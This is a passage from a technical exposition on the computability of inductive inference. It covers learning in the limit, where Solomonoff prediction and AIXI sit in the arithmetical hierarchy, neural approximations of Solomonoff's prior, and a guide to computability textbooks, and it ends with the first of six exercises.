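1. Every finite data sequence has an extension after which the method outputs something other than 1. A program can find such an extension, then an extension of that, and so on. The result is a computable stream on which the method never settles on 1.
2. Some finite data sequence has no such extension. The method then outputs 1 forever on every stream that continues this sequence, including uncomputable ones.

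The method fails either way, so the hypothesis is not Σ2 in the arithmetical sense.

A learner with a halting oracle can verify it. For each program e in turn, the learner checks that e halts on every input n and outputs zₙ, and moves to the next program at the first failure. The oracle helps because the innermost quantifier, ∃s, concerns the program rather than future data.

If this learner outputs the program it is currently checking, it also identifies a program for every computable stream. No computable learner can do that. Suppose one could. After any data σ, it would eventually have to change its guess if only 0s followed or if only 1s followed, because otherwise the same program would be correct for two different streams. A program can therefore search for a continuation that makes the learner change its guess, and by repeating the search it produces a computable stream on which the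 guesses never settle.

In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), the learner receives some data about the computation that produced each output f(x), in addition to the input x and the output itself. If these data include the number of steps, for example, a computable learner can identify every total computable function. It guesses the first program that produces all the outputs seen so far within the given numbers of steps. This works because the step limits ensure that every check finishes, and every wrong program fails on some example.

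### Telling whether a family is learnable

Suppose a program lists a whole family of sets by listing all pairs (i, x) for which x is in Lᵢ. Beros asks how hard it is to tell from the program whether a computable learner can learn the family. Calvert (2014), in *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, asks the same about PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning from random examples. For each criterion in the table, the set of programs for learnable families is complete for the level shown. (Calvert's result compares only classes presented in a suitable form.)

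| Criterion | What the learner must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Finite learning | make a correct first guess | Σ3 |
| PAC learning | probably come close, after a number of examples fixed in advance | Σ3 |
| Identification in the limit | settle on one correct program | Σ4 |
| Behaviorally correct learning | guess correctly from some point on, perhaps with different programs | Σ5 |
| Anomalous learning | settle on one program that is wrong about at most finitely many numbers | Σ5 |

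For identification in the limit, the definition begins "there is a learner such that, for every text". Like "there is a policy", "for every text" is not a number quantifier. But Lenore and Manuel Blum proved that if some computable learner succeeds on all computable texts for a family, then some computable learner succeeds on all texts. We can therefore quantify over programs that produce texts:

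∃ learner ∀k ∀i (if program k produces a text for Lᵢ, the guesses settle on a correct program).

The part in parentheses is Δ3. Adding ∀ makes it Π3, and then adding ∃ makes it Σ4. For behaviorally correct learning, Beros proves that considering only limit computable texts is enough, which gives an upper bound of Σ5.

Beros also gives a family that is behaviorally correctly learnable but not identifiable in the limit. For each program x, let hₓ be the number of inputs on which it halts. The family contains

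- Lₓ, the set of all numbers from x upwards,
- Hₓ, the set of the numbers from x to x + hₓ, or all of Lₓ if hₓ is infinite.

A learner can take the smallest number x and the largest number y seen so far, and count the inputs on which program x has halted so far. It guesses Hₓ if the count is at least y − x, and Lₓ otherwise. If hₓ is finite, the guess is eventually right and stays the same. If hₓ is infinite, the learner may switch forever between two programs, but both list the same set. (Beros's version uses the largest input in place of the count, which fails if program x halts only on input 0.)

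If a learner could identify this family in the limit, a program could list a suitable finite subset of each Lₓ. Let x + m be the largest number in this subset. If hₓ were finite and at least m, then Hₓ would contain the subset and be a proper subset of Lₓ, which a suitable subset rules out. So program x halts on infinitely many inputs exactly when it halts on at least m. We could guess m from the part of the subset listed so far, and so decide in the limit which programs halt on infinitely many inputs. But the set of such programs is Π2-complete, so it is not limit computable.

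Beros uses this family to prove that identification in the limit is Σ4-hard. Given any Σ4 statement, a program can construct a family that contains all the sets above if the statement is false. If it is true, the family contains only finitely many of the infinite ones, along with finite sets that a learner can tell apart from them.

Deciding whether a family is identifiable is much harder than learning it. The learner needs only one limit, but even three nested limits are not enough to decide identifiability, because they yield only Δ4 sets. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) extends such classifications to models of teaching and notes that they provide natural examples of complete sets.

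### Testing theories with uncomputable predictions

Kelly and Schulte prove that a program can test some theories even though it cannot derive their predictions to compare them with the data.

A program can sometimes refute a theory even though no program can compute all of the theory's predictions. Suppose a theory predicts that zₙ is 0 if program n runs forever when given its own number as input, and s + 1 if it halts after exactly s steps. No program can compute all of these predictions, because that would solve the halting problem. But if any observed zₙ differs from the prediction, a program can eventually refute the theory with certainty. If the observed zₙ is s + 1, the program runs program n on its own number for s steps and rejects the theory unless program n halts at exactly that point. If the observed zₙ is 0, it keeps running program n and rejects the theory if program n ever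 halts.

Kelly and Schulte construct a theory whose predictions lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, although a program can still refute it with certainty. They begin with a stream that records the true answers to questions at every level. We check each answer against answers one level below, so the hypothesis that a data stream z matches this stream is Π2, with the form ∀x ∃y R(z, x, y). They then attach to the x-th item the smallest y for which R holds. A program now only has to check that each attached number satisfies R and that no smaller one does, so the new hypothesis is Π1.

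This requires infinitely many possible observations. If every observation is 0 or 1 and a refutable theory is true of exactly one stream, a program can compute the theory's predictions. To predict z₁₀, the program runs the refutation method on all possible data sequences of increasing length until it has rejected every sequence with a 0 in tenth place or every sequence with a 1 there. This must happen eventually, because otherwise the unrejected sequences with the wrong bit would form an infinite tree, and an infinite branch of it would be a second stream on which the theory is true.

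The result also creates a problem for Bayesian methods, because they must give a theory probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. The program in the small example may detect a contradiction much later. Suppose a computable Bayesian method also became confident in that example's theory when it was true. We could then compute the theory's n-th prediction, zₙ, by searching for any data sequence of length at least n after which the method gives the theory a positive probability. Any such sequence must agree with the theory, so we could read zₙ from it. But no program can compute these predictions, so no such method exists. Kelly and Schulte prove that for their stronger theory, even Bayesian methods at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy fail.

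They add that every Bayesian method does succeed on a set of streams to which its own prior assigns probability 1. They leave the reader to decide whether success on every stream is too much to ask or success with probability 1 is too little.

### Whether convergence in the limit is a useful standard

The value of convergence in the limit is open to doubt, because it sets no deadline for settling on the correct answer and gives no signal when a method has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the standard by comparing what different methods achieve. A skeptic who never goes beyond the evidence avoids error, but if all ravens are black, the skeptic never answers whether they are. No method can give certainty in that case, so convergence is the most we can ask for.

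One complaint about convergence as a standard is that it allows any behavior in the short run. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, replies that among the methods that converge, we should prefer those that minimize changes of opinion along the way. Kelly uses this preference to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories.

In Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some time t are green and all later ones are blue. A method that answers "all green" until it sees a blue emerald changes its answer at most once. Suppose another method starts by answering that the color will change at some future time. We can show it green emeralds until it switches to "all green", as it must if it converges, and then show it a blue one. It has to change its answer at least twice, so under the additional requirement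 we should answer "all green" from the start.

Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, takes the book's central claim to be that computability should replace probability as the main concept in the study of induction, and he objects to this as an "extravagant thesis".

Genin and Kelly (2017) later brought probability back by extending the topological approach to hypotheses about the probability distribution behind random samples. In this setting, a method verifies a hypothesis if it almost surely settles on the hypothesis when it is true, and wrongly accepts it with at most some small probability chosen in advance. They prove in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that such a method exists exactly when the hypothesis is open, meaning that if it is true of a distribution, it is also true of all sufficiently similar ones. For example, we can verify that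 a coin is biased but not that it is exactly fair. Lin (2024) argues in *Unified Inductive Logic* that a single principle justifies standards of inference that formal learning theory, statistics and supervised learning have assumed separately.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives a finite bound on the total extra prediction loss when the data come from a computable source. Convergence in the limit does not require a bound, but it must hold on every stream. To compare the two, we can define M's probability for "there are only finitely many 1s" after data x as the share of M(x) that belongs to streams with finitely many 1s. On every computable stream, this probability converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

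We can still choose data that mislead M. We add zeros until the hypothesis's probability exceeds 0.9, then a single 1, then zeros until it exceeds 0.9 again, and so on. The hypothesis is false on the resulting stream, but its probability keeps rising above 0.9. This does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because the stream is uncomputable. The method that outputs 1 after each 0 and 0 after each 1 still meets its standard on this stream, since it never settles on "true". But it makes no predictions, and it never settles on "false" either.

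## What a placement says about practical use

A level in the arithmetical hierarchy describes how hard it is to compute an exactly defined object for every input, with unlimited time and memory. Whether anyone can use that object, or something close to it, depends on other facts as well. Before accepting an argument that moves from a level to a practical verdict, we can ask:

- Does the level belong to the probability of a string, a prediction, a value or a policy?
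- Does the result cover only the exact object, or also everything within ε of it?
- Does a lower bound hold for every universal machine, or only for a specially built one?
- Does the claim concern one program for all inputs, or a fixed finite set of inputs?
- If a program's guesses converge, can anyone bound how long they take?
- If the verdict is about performance, on which data or in which environments?

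### "Uncomputable, therefore useless"

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth writes that if Solomonoff prediction is essentially uncomputable, it "cannot be of any help" in guiding the inferences of people or machines. Neth argues separately against computable approximations, but the step from "uncomputable" to "no help" does not hold in general. Uncomputability means that no program can compute M's predictions to arbitrary precision, but it does not rule out partial knowledge of M.

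Suppose we find a 300,000-bit program that prints a 1,000,000-bit file x. Then M(x) is at least 2^(−300,000), so M's total loss on the file is at most 300,000 bits. A predictor that loses 400,000 bits on the same file is therefore at least 100,000 bits worse than M, and we know this without computing M(x).

The proof of uncomputability also shows that a very general computable predictor cannot be very simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether a simple computable predictor could be universal over large sets of sequences. Putnam's construction takes any predictor with a k-bit program and produces a sequence that the predictor never learns. This sequence has a program of at most k + c bits, where c is a constant. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have a program of more than n − c bits.

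### "Limit computable, therefore feasible"

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes Solomonoff's prior as semicomputable, "meaning we can approximate it increasingly well using computable functions". This is true of M(x), whose lower bounds only rise, but not of M's predictions, which the same passage defines as quotients. The predictions are only limit computable, so a later guess can be worse than an earlier one.

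Neither case has a computable modulus of convergence, so no program can compute how long we have to wait for a given accuracy. Waiting times can be very long even for tiny programs. Among the Turing machines with five states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the slowest takes more steps than a power tower of fifteen 10s.

Even "computable" does not mean feasible, as the search through more than 10^414 histories for AIMU's value showed.

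### "Not limit computable, therefore beyond approximation"

In the abstract of their 2015 paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter write that AIXI "is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". In the next sentence they present an ε-optimal version that is limit computable.

Both sentences can be true because the first is about exactly optimal policies, which are harder to compute when actions tie, and the second is about nearly optimal ones.

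For some universal mixtures, no program's guesses settle on an exactly optimal policy. If value is defined recursively, though, then for every ε > 0 some program's guesses settle on a policy that loses less than ε. Under Hutter's iterative definition, sometimes no limit computable method can find even a 1/9-optimal policy.

### Results quoted too broadly

In the introduction to their companion paper on Solomonoff induction, Leike and Hutter write without qualification that M̄ and M̄norm are not limit computable. The caption of their table adds that the lower bounds hold only for specific universal machines. Someone who read only the introduction would assume the result holds for all universal machines. That is correct for M̄, but for M̄norm the proof covers only specially built machines. The proof that a 1/9-optimal AIXI can solve the halting problem is limited in the same way.

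Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI with a finite lifetime is not computable for any universal machine. In this theorem, the lifetime is an input. An agent that lives for exactly a million steps is computable, because all its choices fit in a finite table.

### "Higher level, therefore more intelligent"

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which trains a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor, describes Solomonoff induction as "a theoretically best possible but uncomputable prediction algorithm" for all prediction tasks. But uncomputability does not measure ability. M's guarantee covers data from computable sources, and M fails on some limit computable sequences where another limit computable predictor succeeds.

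An agent at a higher level can also perform worse. Iterative AINU has an upper bound of Δ4, compared with Δ3 for recursive AINU, yet it collects a hundredth of the reward in the earlier example with actions α and β. Similarly, an agent that ignores its rewards and chooses its n-th action according to whether program n halts on every input learns nothing, yet no limit computable method can produce its behavior.

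*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also claims in its full title that self-improvement and singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". The contrast with Solomonoff induction cannot support this claim by itself. Every program falls short of Solomonoff induction, so the shortfall does not show which programs will improve or by how much.

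### Whether an ideal has to be limit computable

Leike and Hutter's requirement that any ideal be limit computable was one of their reasons for preferring the recursive value to the iterative one.

Limit computability seems too strict as a condition for guiding practice. Leike and Hutter themselves mention "impressive applications" that AIXI had already inspired by 2015, citing work on a program called MC-AIXI-CTW. Its designers started from AIXI's definition and replaced the parts they could not compute, years before anyone had published a limit computable version. The condition is also too weak to ensure usefulness, since it puts no limit on how long one must wait for the right answer.

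Neth objects that the usual defenses of Solomonoff prediction conflict. One complaint about M is that it depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, M may give a higher probability to another zero with one machine and to a one with another, because a suitably strange machine has a shorter program for "ten zeros, then ones" than for all zeros. Defenders reply that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer a second complaint, that M is uncomputable, by saying that computable approximations exist. But different computable approximations need not converge to each other, so a defender who relies on them can no longer use the first reply.

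We can construct such a pair. Let A be any computable approximation, and let z be the computable sequence that Putnam's construction produces against A. Let B be an equal mixture of A and the measure that gives z probability 1. B is also computable. If the data follow z, the two predictors disagree forever, because A keeps giving the actual next bit a probability below 0.6 while B's probability for it goes to 1.

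Sterkenburg explains why both count as approximations of Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and resource limits under which that predictor is the only program the machine can run.

A defender could answer that the approximations do agree if we let computing time grow without limit before adding data. But this answer is open to Sterkenburg's earlier objection that a forecaster who lets a program decide when to stop computing loses the universal guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that if no program can decide this, we can no longer say that the ideal is effectively within reach.

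In 1997, Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this defense to ideal epistemology, which studies norms of rationality that people can approximate but never fully satisfy. On this view, more computing power brings us closer to the ideal, and machine learning may have been approaching it over its history.

Sterkenburg replies that the story is empty as a description of machine learning, because every computable method counts as an approximation for some machine. As advice, Sterkenburg argues, it doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal machines to choose or which approximations are better in the short run, leaving only the recommendation to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions that every real learning method has to make.

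An ideal can also be valuable for its theorems alone. M's loss bounds show what is possible with unlimited computation, whether or not anyone can approximate M. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that such theoretical limits, and the distance of practical models from them, become more relevant as models become more general. But we can only partly measure this distance. If we find a short program for a string, we can show that a model does much worse than M on it. There is no general method for showing that a model is close to M, because that would require tight upper bounds on M.

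### Time limits and restricted classes

Hutter's AIXItl makes AIXI computable by limiting programs to a length l and a running time t per step. It first searches all proofs up to some length for programs that provably never overestimate the value of their own policies. At each step it runs all of these programs, each of which outputs an action and a value, and takes the action with the highest value. This takes time proportional to t · 2^l. With l = 100 there are about 10^30 programs to consider, so nobody can run AIXItl with useful limits even though it is computable.

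MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues described in 2011, restricts the class of environments. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting (CTW), which mixes all rules for predicting the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. There are 458,330 ways to choose which of the last five bits to consult in each case, but CTW computes the exact mixture by updating only six nodes of a tree for each new bit. To choose actions, the program samples possible futures at random rather than searching all of them. It learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

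Learning can also shorten a search through programs. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, a universal search takes about 2^ℓ · T steps to find a solution that has an ℓ-bit description and runs in T steps. With ℓ = 40 and T = 1,000, this is about 10^15 steps. If experience with similar problems leads to a code that describes the same solution in 25 bits, the search takes about 3 · 10^10 steps. One way to obtain such a code is to give short names to program fragments that have often been useful.

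### Neural networks trained on random programs

A more recent approach trains a neural network to make the predictions directly. In Genewein and colleagues' account, each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some distribution, and training adjusts the network to lower its log loss on the next symbol. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian mixture over the sources, weighted by how often training uses them. A network that reached this minimum would therefore make the mixture's predictions without further changes to its parameters.

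In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated M with the outputs of random programs. They limited the programs' length and running time and dropped those that printed nothing within the time limit. As the limits grow, the distribution of the outputs converges to a normalized version of Solomonoff's prior.

Most random programs print very simple strings. Choosing each symbol of a program according to the two before it made non-trivial programs 137 times more common. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the prior remains universal when the distribution of programs is changed in this way, because the result is the M of some other universal machine. Networks trained on data from these programs predicted better on tasks outside their training, such as reversing a string.

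Nobody can compare such a network with M itself, so the most precise tests use smaller classes for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. For coins whose bias changes at unknown times, trained networks' total loss over 256 flips was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact predictor's. Networks also matched the exact predictor on sources that CTW predicts exactly, but only up to the sequence length they were trained on. At 1,024 steps, four times that length, Transformers failed badly, while LSTMs, an older type of network, got only somewhat worse.

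Large language models provide less direct evidence. Chinchilla 70B, trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the standard format PNG, and audio to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the standard format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, and when it is included, Chinchilla does worse than both formats on the gigabyte of test data. Genewein and colleagues also cite tests in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian predictors satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

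Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that untrained neural networks with random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, with complexity measured by a standard compression algorithm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls for research into how far successful architectures have such a "pseudo-universal" bias. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but sees no reason to treat a bias tied to one compression algorithm as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior.

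### How much a small training error can cost

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a network that approximates an ideal predictor. The ideal is a mixture ξ over all estimable measures, so it has no missing probability. The network's expected total loss on training sequences exceeds the ideal's by at most η bits. Li and Teng measure error by summing the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities over the whole sequence.

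Averaged over the training distribution of environments, the network's total error exceeds the ideal's by at most η · ln 2. But in an environment with weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. For a universal mixture, this is about η · 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program.

The construction puts the errors on sequences that rarely appear in training. Suppose an environment always produces the same sequence z and has weight 2^(−20), and some beginning of z has about the same probability under ξ. After this beginning, let the network predict 1/2 for each of the next 10,485 bits of z. The change adds less than 0.01 bits to the expected loss, because training sequences almost never begin this way. But in the environment that produces z, each of these predictions adds 1/2 to the error, for a total of more than 5,000, while the ideal predictor's total error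 is at most 20 · ln 2, or about 14.

This also corrects a formula in Genewein and colleagues' review. They divide a network's loss into the randomness of the source, the extra loss the ideal predictor incurs while learning the source, and the gap between the ideal predictor and the network. They measure the gap with the ideal predictor's probabilities, so the formula is exact only on average over environments. In a single environment, the gap can be far larger.

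The bounds suggest raising the share of rare but important tasks in the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a millionth of the data and η is 0.01, the term η/w for the family is 10,000. If we raise its share to one percent and train to the same η, the term falls to 1. Changing the universal machine can greatly weaken a guarantee, though. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, a guarantee for one carries over to the other with η multiplied by about 4^c, which is roughly a million for c = 10. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all of their proofs, then checked and revised them.

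### Why experiments do not change a placement

*Understanding is Compression* (2024) claims that large models make it possible "to bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff priors". A model can do this for particular kinds of data if its predictions converge to those of the true source, but not for all computable sources. A trained network is a program, so Putnam's construction applies to it.

Li and Teng's theorem makes the limitation more precise. If a program's loss exceeded that of ξ by only a finite η, however long the sequence, its total error would be finite in every computable environment. Its predictions would then converge on every computable sequence, which no program can achieve. So for any fixed network that can process sequences of any length, the gap η grows without limit as the sequences get longer.

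A network can succeed on short sequences even though M's predictions are at Δ2. There are finitely many strings of up to 256 bits, so a finite table could hold M's predictions for all of them to any fixed precision. A network that matched the table perfectly would not change the level of M's predictions, which depends on strings of every length.

Failures don't show that a problem is uncomputable either. The Transformers that failed at 1,024 steps were predicting data that CTW, an ordinary program, predicts optimally at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect the cause was how Transformers represent positions in a sequence. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that favors short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard training methods failed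 to find it from a random start.

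## What computability theory to learn, and from which books

How much computability theory a reader needs depends on the purpose. Understanding a statement such as "ε-optimal AIXI is Δ2" requires only knowing what the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy mean, what an oracle machine is and how a program's successive outputs can converge. Checking the proof also involves building reductions and working with approximations of real numbers. Proving a new result requires knowing various complete and inseparable sets to encode and, for reflective oracles, some theory of infinite trees.

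### Prerequisites for each result

The table lists the main results, the concepts that their proofs use and the section that covers each one.

| Result | Concepts | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Post's theorem | oracle machines, the jump, coding a finite computation as a number | Classifying a set by counting quantifiers |
| Limit lemma | oracle machines, Σ2 and Π2 formulas | Limit computability and answers revised finitely often |
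| M is Σ1 and its predictions are Δ2 | running programs in parallel, approximating quotients | Placing Solomonoff's prior and its variants |
| AIXI is Δ3, and ε-optimal AIXI is Δ2 | value functions, discounting, comparing real numbers | Placing AIXI and related agents |
| M is not estimable | diagonalization, weights in a mixture | Proving that a placement cannot be lowered |
| M̄ is not limit computable | Π2-complete sets, universal machines | Proving that a placement cannot be lowered |
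| For some universal mixture, AIXI has no limit computable optimal policy | inseparable sets, halting oracles | Proving that a placement cannot be lowered |
| Some reflective oracle is limit computable | fixed-point theorems, infinite trees with finite branching | Reflective oracles and their degree of uncomputability |
| Some reflective oracle is low | the jump, the low basis theorem | Reflective oracles and their degree of uncomputability |
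| Bayesian agents with a reflective oracle can have a grain of truth | semimeasures, value functions | Agents that use a reflective oracle to model agents like themselves |
| Telling whether a family is identifiable in the limit is Σ4-complete | Π2-complete sets, sets of programs defined by what the programs compute | Classifying learning problems instead of agents |

The table omits two theorems because so many proofs use them without comment. The parameter theorem, also called the s-m-n theorem, states that a program can take a number x and output the text of a new program with x built in. Reductions that begin "given x, we can write a program that ..." rely on it. The recursion theorem states that a program can use its own text. We need it for machines that query an oracle about themselves.

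### What to leave out

Many textbooks devote many pages to priority arguments, which aren't needed for any result in the table. Post asked whether some computably enumerable set is uncomputable but easier than the halting problem. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found such sets in the 1950s using a priority argument. This method builds a set in stages to meet infinitely many requirements, and work done for a less important requirement can be undone to meet a more important one.

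Most of the theory of Turing degrees can also wait. A Turing degree is a class of sets that are all computable from one another. For the results here, we need the degrees of the repeated jumps, the low degrees and the PA degrees, but not the theorems about how the degrees are ordered.

The analytical hierarchy extends the arithmetical one by allowing quantifiers over functions or sets of numbers. A reader only needs to recognize such a quantifier, as in "there is a policy such that".

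### What to learn outside computability

Working out the levels of M and AIXI takes little more than sums over finite strings. Theorems that hold "with probability 1" need measure theory, because they are about sets of infinite sequences. The main fact to learn is that the probabilities of all finite prefixes determine a probability measure on infinite sequences. The convergence theorems also use martingales, which are fair betting strategies described as random processes. Leike's thesis covers these subjects in sections 2.1, 2.2 and 3.3.

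The reader needs to know the reinforcement learning concepts of policies, value functions and discounting, which are covered in Leike's sections 4.1 and 4.2. Standard courses spend most of their time on Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. In AIXI's environments, the next percept can depend on the whole history, so the usual learning algorithms for Markov decision processes are not a prerequisite. The results on several agents also require Nash equilibria, and Leike's chapter 7 has a table that translates between the terms of reinforcement learning and game theory.

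### Books for a first course

Weber's *Computability Theory* (2012) comes closest to what this subject requires. In 203 pages, it goes from Turing machines to the arithmetical hierarchy, complete sets and the limit lemma. Hunacek (2012), reviewing the book, praises its intuitive explanations and notes that readers don't need a previous course in logic. The book has no solutions to its exercises, which is a drawback for someone studying alone. Simpson's free lecture notes can help, since they include solutions to some homework and exam problems. They cover the hierarchy in chapter 4 and oracles in chapter 5.

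Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* (third edition, 2012) is a better start for someone who has never seen a Turing machine. Only chapters 3 to 6 are about computability, and the book has no chapter on the arithmetical hierarchy. MIT OpenCourseWare has a reading list for a course based on the book. The course reaches Turing machines in the fifth lecture and covers chapters 3 to 5 and section 6.1, on the recursion theorem. It skips section 6.3, on Turing reducibility, which a reader interested in this subject should also read.

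Enderton's *Computability Theory* (2011) suits readers who also want the connection to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which they will need for PA degrees. It has one chapter on logic and one on degrees of unsolvability. The publisher's description also lists forcing and determinacy, but neither is in a chapter title. Hunacek, after only a quick look at Enderton's book, found Weber's somewhat more accessible.

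Cutland's *Computability* (1980) covers reducibility and degrees in chapter 9 and the second recursion theorem in chapter 11. Hunacek points out that it does not cover the arithmetical hierarchy, so a reader would need a second book almost immediately.

Two other books approach computability from logic. Avigad's *Mathematical Logic and Computation* introduces the hierarchy in section 10.2, in its chapter on first-order arithmetic, and turns to computability in chapter 11. The LessWrong post *Book Review* recommends *Computability and Logic* to computer scientists who want to branch out into logic. The reviewer found the book easy, but already knew the computability material.

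For a free overview before buying anything, there is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, whose third section surveys computability theory.

### More advanced books

Soare's *Turing Computability* (2016) has full proofs of the results that Weber introduces. The limit lemma is in section 3.6, Post's theorem in 4.2, and the classification of Fin, Tot and Cof in 4.3. The book also covers the low basis theorem (3.7) and PA degrees (chapter 10). The plan of its 2011 draft, *Computability Theory and Applications*, matches the published book only for the first seven chapters. In the published book, the part on trees, which contains the chapter on PA degrees, replaced a planned part on more difficult priority arguments.

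Leike cites André Nies's *Computability and Randomness* (2009) for the definition of the hierarchy, many-one reductions and Post's theorem, all of which are in its first chapter. *Algorithmic Randomness and Complexity* (2010), by Rod Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt, is a much larger reference on the same subject. Neither book is needed to place M or AIXI in the hierarchy.

The standard reference for M is *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Section 4.5 of the third edition (2008) is Leike's source for the facts that M is lower semicomputable and that every lower semicomputable measure is estimable. The fourth edition appeared in 2019, so theorem numbers in older papers may not match it. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is a textbook on AIXI and its variants.

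### Chapter 6 of Leike's thesis as a bridge

Leike's chapter 6 connects the textbooks to the research papers. It classifies M, AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp in about 25 pages. Only two of those pages cover background on computability, so the chapter is a good place to practise using the hierarchy after learning it elsewhere.

In the diagrams of environments, circles are random events, rectangles are steps of the environment, and diamonds are the agent's choices. "Heaven" means a reward of 1 forever and "hell" a reward of 0 forever. The proof that AIXI is not computable also relies on the convergence theorem in section 4.2.3.

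Leike's proof that an ε-optimal policy is at the same level as the value function shows why proofs are worth checking carefully. It takes fractions spaced ε/2 apart between 0 and 1 and, for each action, looks for a fraction q less than ε/2 from the action's value V. The proof treats |q − V| < ε/2 as a Δn statement whenever V is Δn-computable. If the statement is true, we can confirm it by approximating V closely enough, so it is Σn. But it need not be Πn, and therefore need not be Δn.

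For a counterexample with n = 1, take the estimable function V(e) = 1 − h(e), where h(e) is again 2^(−s) if program e halts on its own number after exactly s steps, and 0 if it never halts. Let ε = 1/2 and q = 3/4. Then V(e) is less than 1/4 away from q exactly when program e halts on its own number after two or more steps. No program can decide, for every e, whether this happens.

The theorem itself survives. Leike's policy uses the first suitable combination of fractions in a fixed order, which requires ruling out all the earlier ones. If it instead uses the first combination that a search confirms, nothing has to be ruled out. The search always succeeds because some fraction on the grid is close enough to each value. (As noted earlier, the tolerance also has to shrink from step to step.)

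### Three routes

To read the theorems, a reader can work through Weber's chapters 3 to 5 and the first section of chapter 6, skipping the section on priority arguments. The next parts to read are the first two sections of chapter 7, on relativization and the hierarchy, and the section on the limit lemma in chapter 8. After that, Leike's section 6.1 and the tables of results at the start of that chapter should be readable. Someone who already knows the halting problem and computably enumerable sets can start at Weber's chapter 6.

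To check the proofs, read these parts of Soare's 2016 book:

- 1.4 to 1.6 for Turing machines, the parameter theorem and unsolvable problems
- 2.1 and 2.2 for computably enumerable sets and the recursion theorem
- 3.2 to 3.6 for oracle machines, the jump and the limit lemma
- 4.1 to 4.3 for the hierarchy and complete sets

The next readings are section 4.5 of Li and Vitányi, and chapters 2, 4 and 6 of Leike. For reflective oracles, the additional readings are Soare's section 3.7 and chapters 8 and 10, followed by Leike's chapter 7. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* should come last because it corrects and extends the earlier construction.

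Readers who want to prove new results will benefit from doing the exercises in Soare's chapter 4, not only reading the proofs. A lower bound usually begins with a known complete set, and the exercises teach one to recognize which set fits a problem. Soare's section 4.3.5, on standard forms for Σ3 sets, is useful for agents whose level is above Δ3. For reflective oracles, chapter 9 covers what kinds of infinite branches a computable tree must have. Nies or Downey and Hirschfeldt are useful for questions about random sequences, and the 2024 textbook for questions about a new kind of agent. Priority arguments are worth learning at this stage only for problems that require a computably enumerable set with several conflicting properties.

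### Clashes of notation

The word "recursive" causes the most confusion. Logicians used it to mean "computable" for about sixty years, although, as the logician Leo Harrington remarked, "Recursion Theory is not about recursion." According to Soare's preface to the 2011 draft, Alonzo Church and Kleene began this usage around 1936, and Gödel objected to it. Soare argued against it in a 1996 article, and by 1999 most researchers at a major conference in the field had switched to "computable" and "computably enumerable".

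Some papers still use the older terms. Leike and Hutter call the Σ1 sets "recursively enumerable" and the Δ1 sets "recursive", but in the same paper "recursive AIXI" means the agent whose value is defined by recursion. Recursive AIXI is not computable, so a reader who takes "recursive" to mean "computable" there would get the main result backwards.

"Computable" is ambiguous too. When a paper applies it to a real-valued function, it usually means "estimable".

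Some symbols also change meaning between fields:

| Symbol or term | In computability textbooks | In papers on M and AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| K | the set of programs that halt on their own number | Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program |
| W | with an index e, the set of inputs on which program e halts | in Leike's thesis, the iterative value |
| φ | with an index e, the function that program e computes | often a program's successive guesses at a value |
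| ε | often the empty string | the empty string or a small positive number |
| halting oracle | 0′ | sometimes also an oracle for a higher level |

Leike and Hutter model environments as "conditional semimeasures", but warn that these do not give conditional probabilities, so you still have to divide to get the probability of the next percept.

Leike's thesis defines the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy with a "quantifier-free formula", while the 2015 paper uses a computable relation. The thesis adds that the formula can be read as a computable relation, and it is best to read it that way throughout.

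### Six problems

Here H(e, x, s) again means that program e halts on input x within s steps.

1. Place the set of programs that halt on infinitely many inputs.
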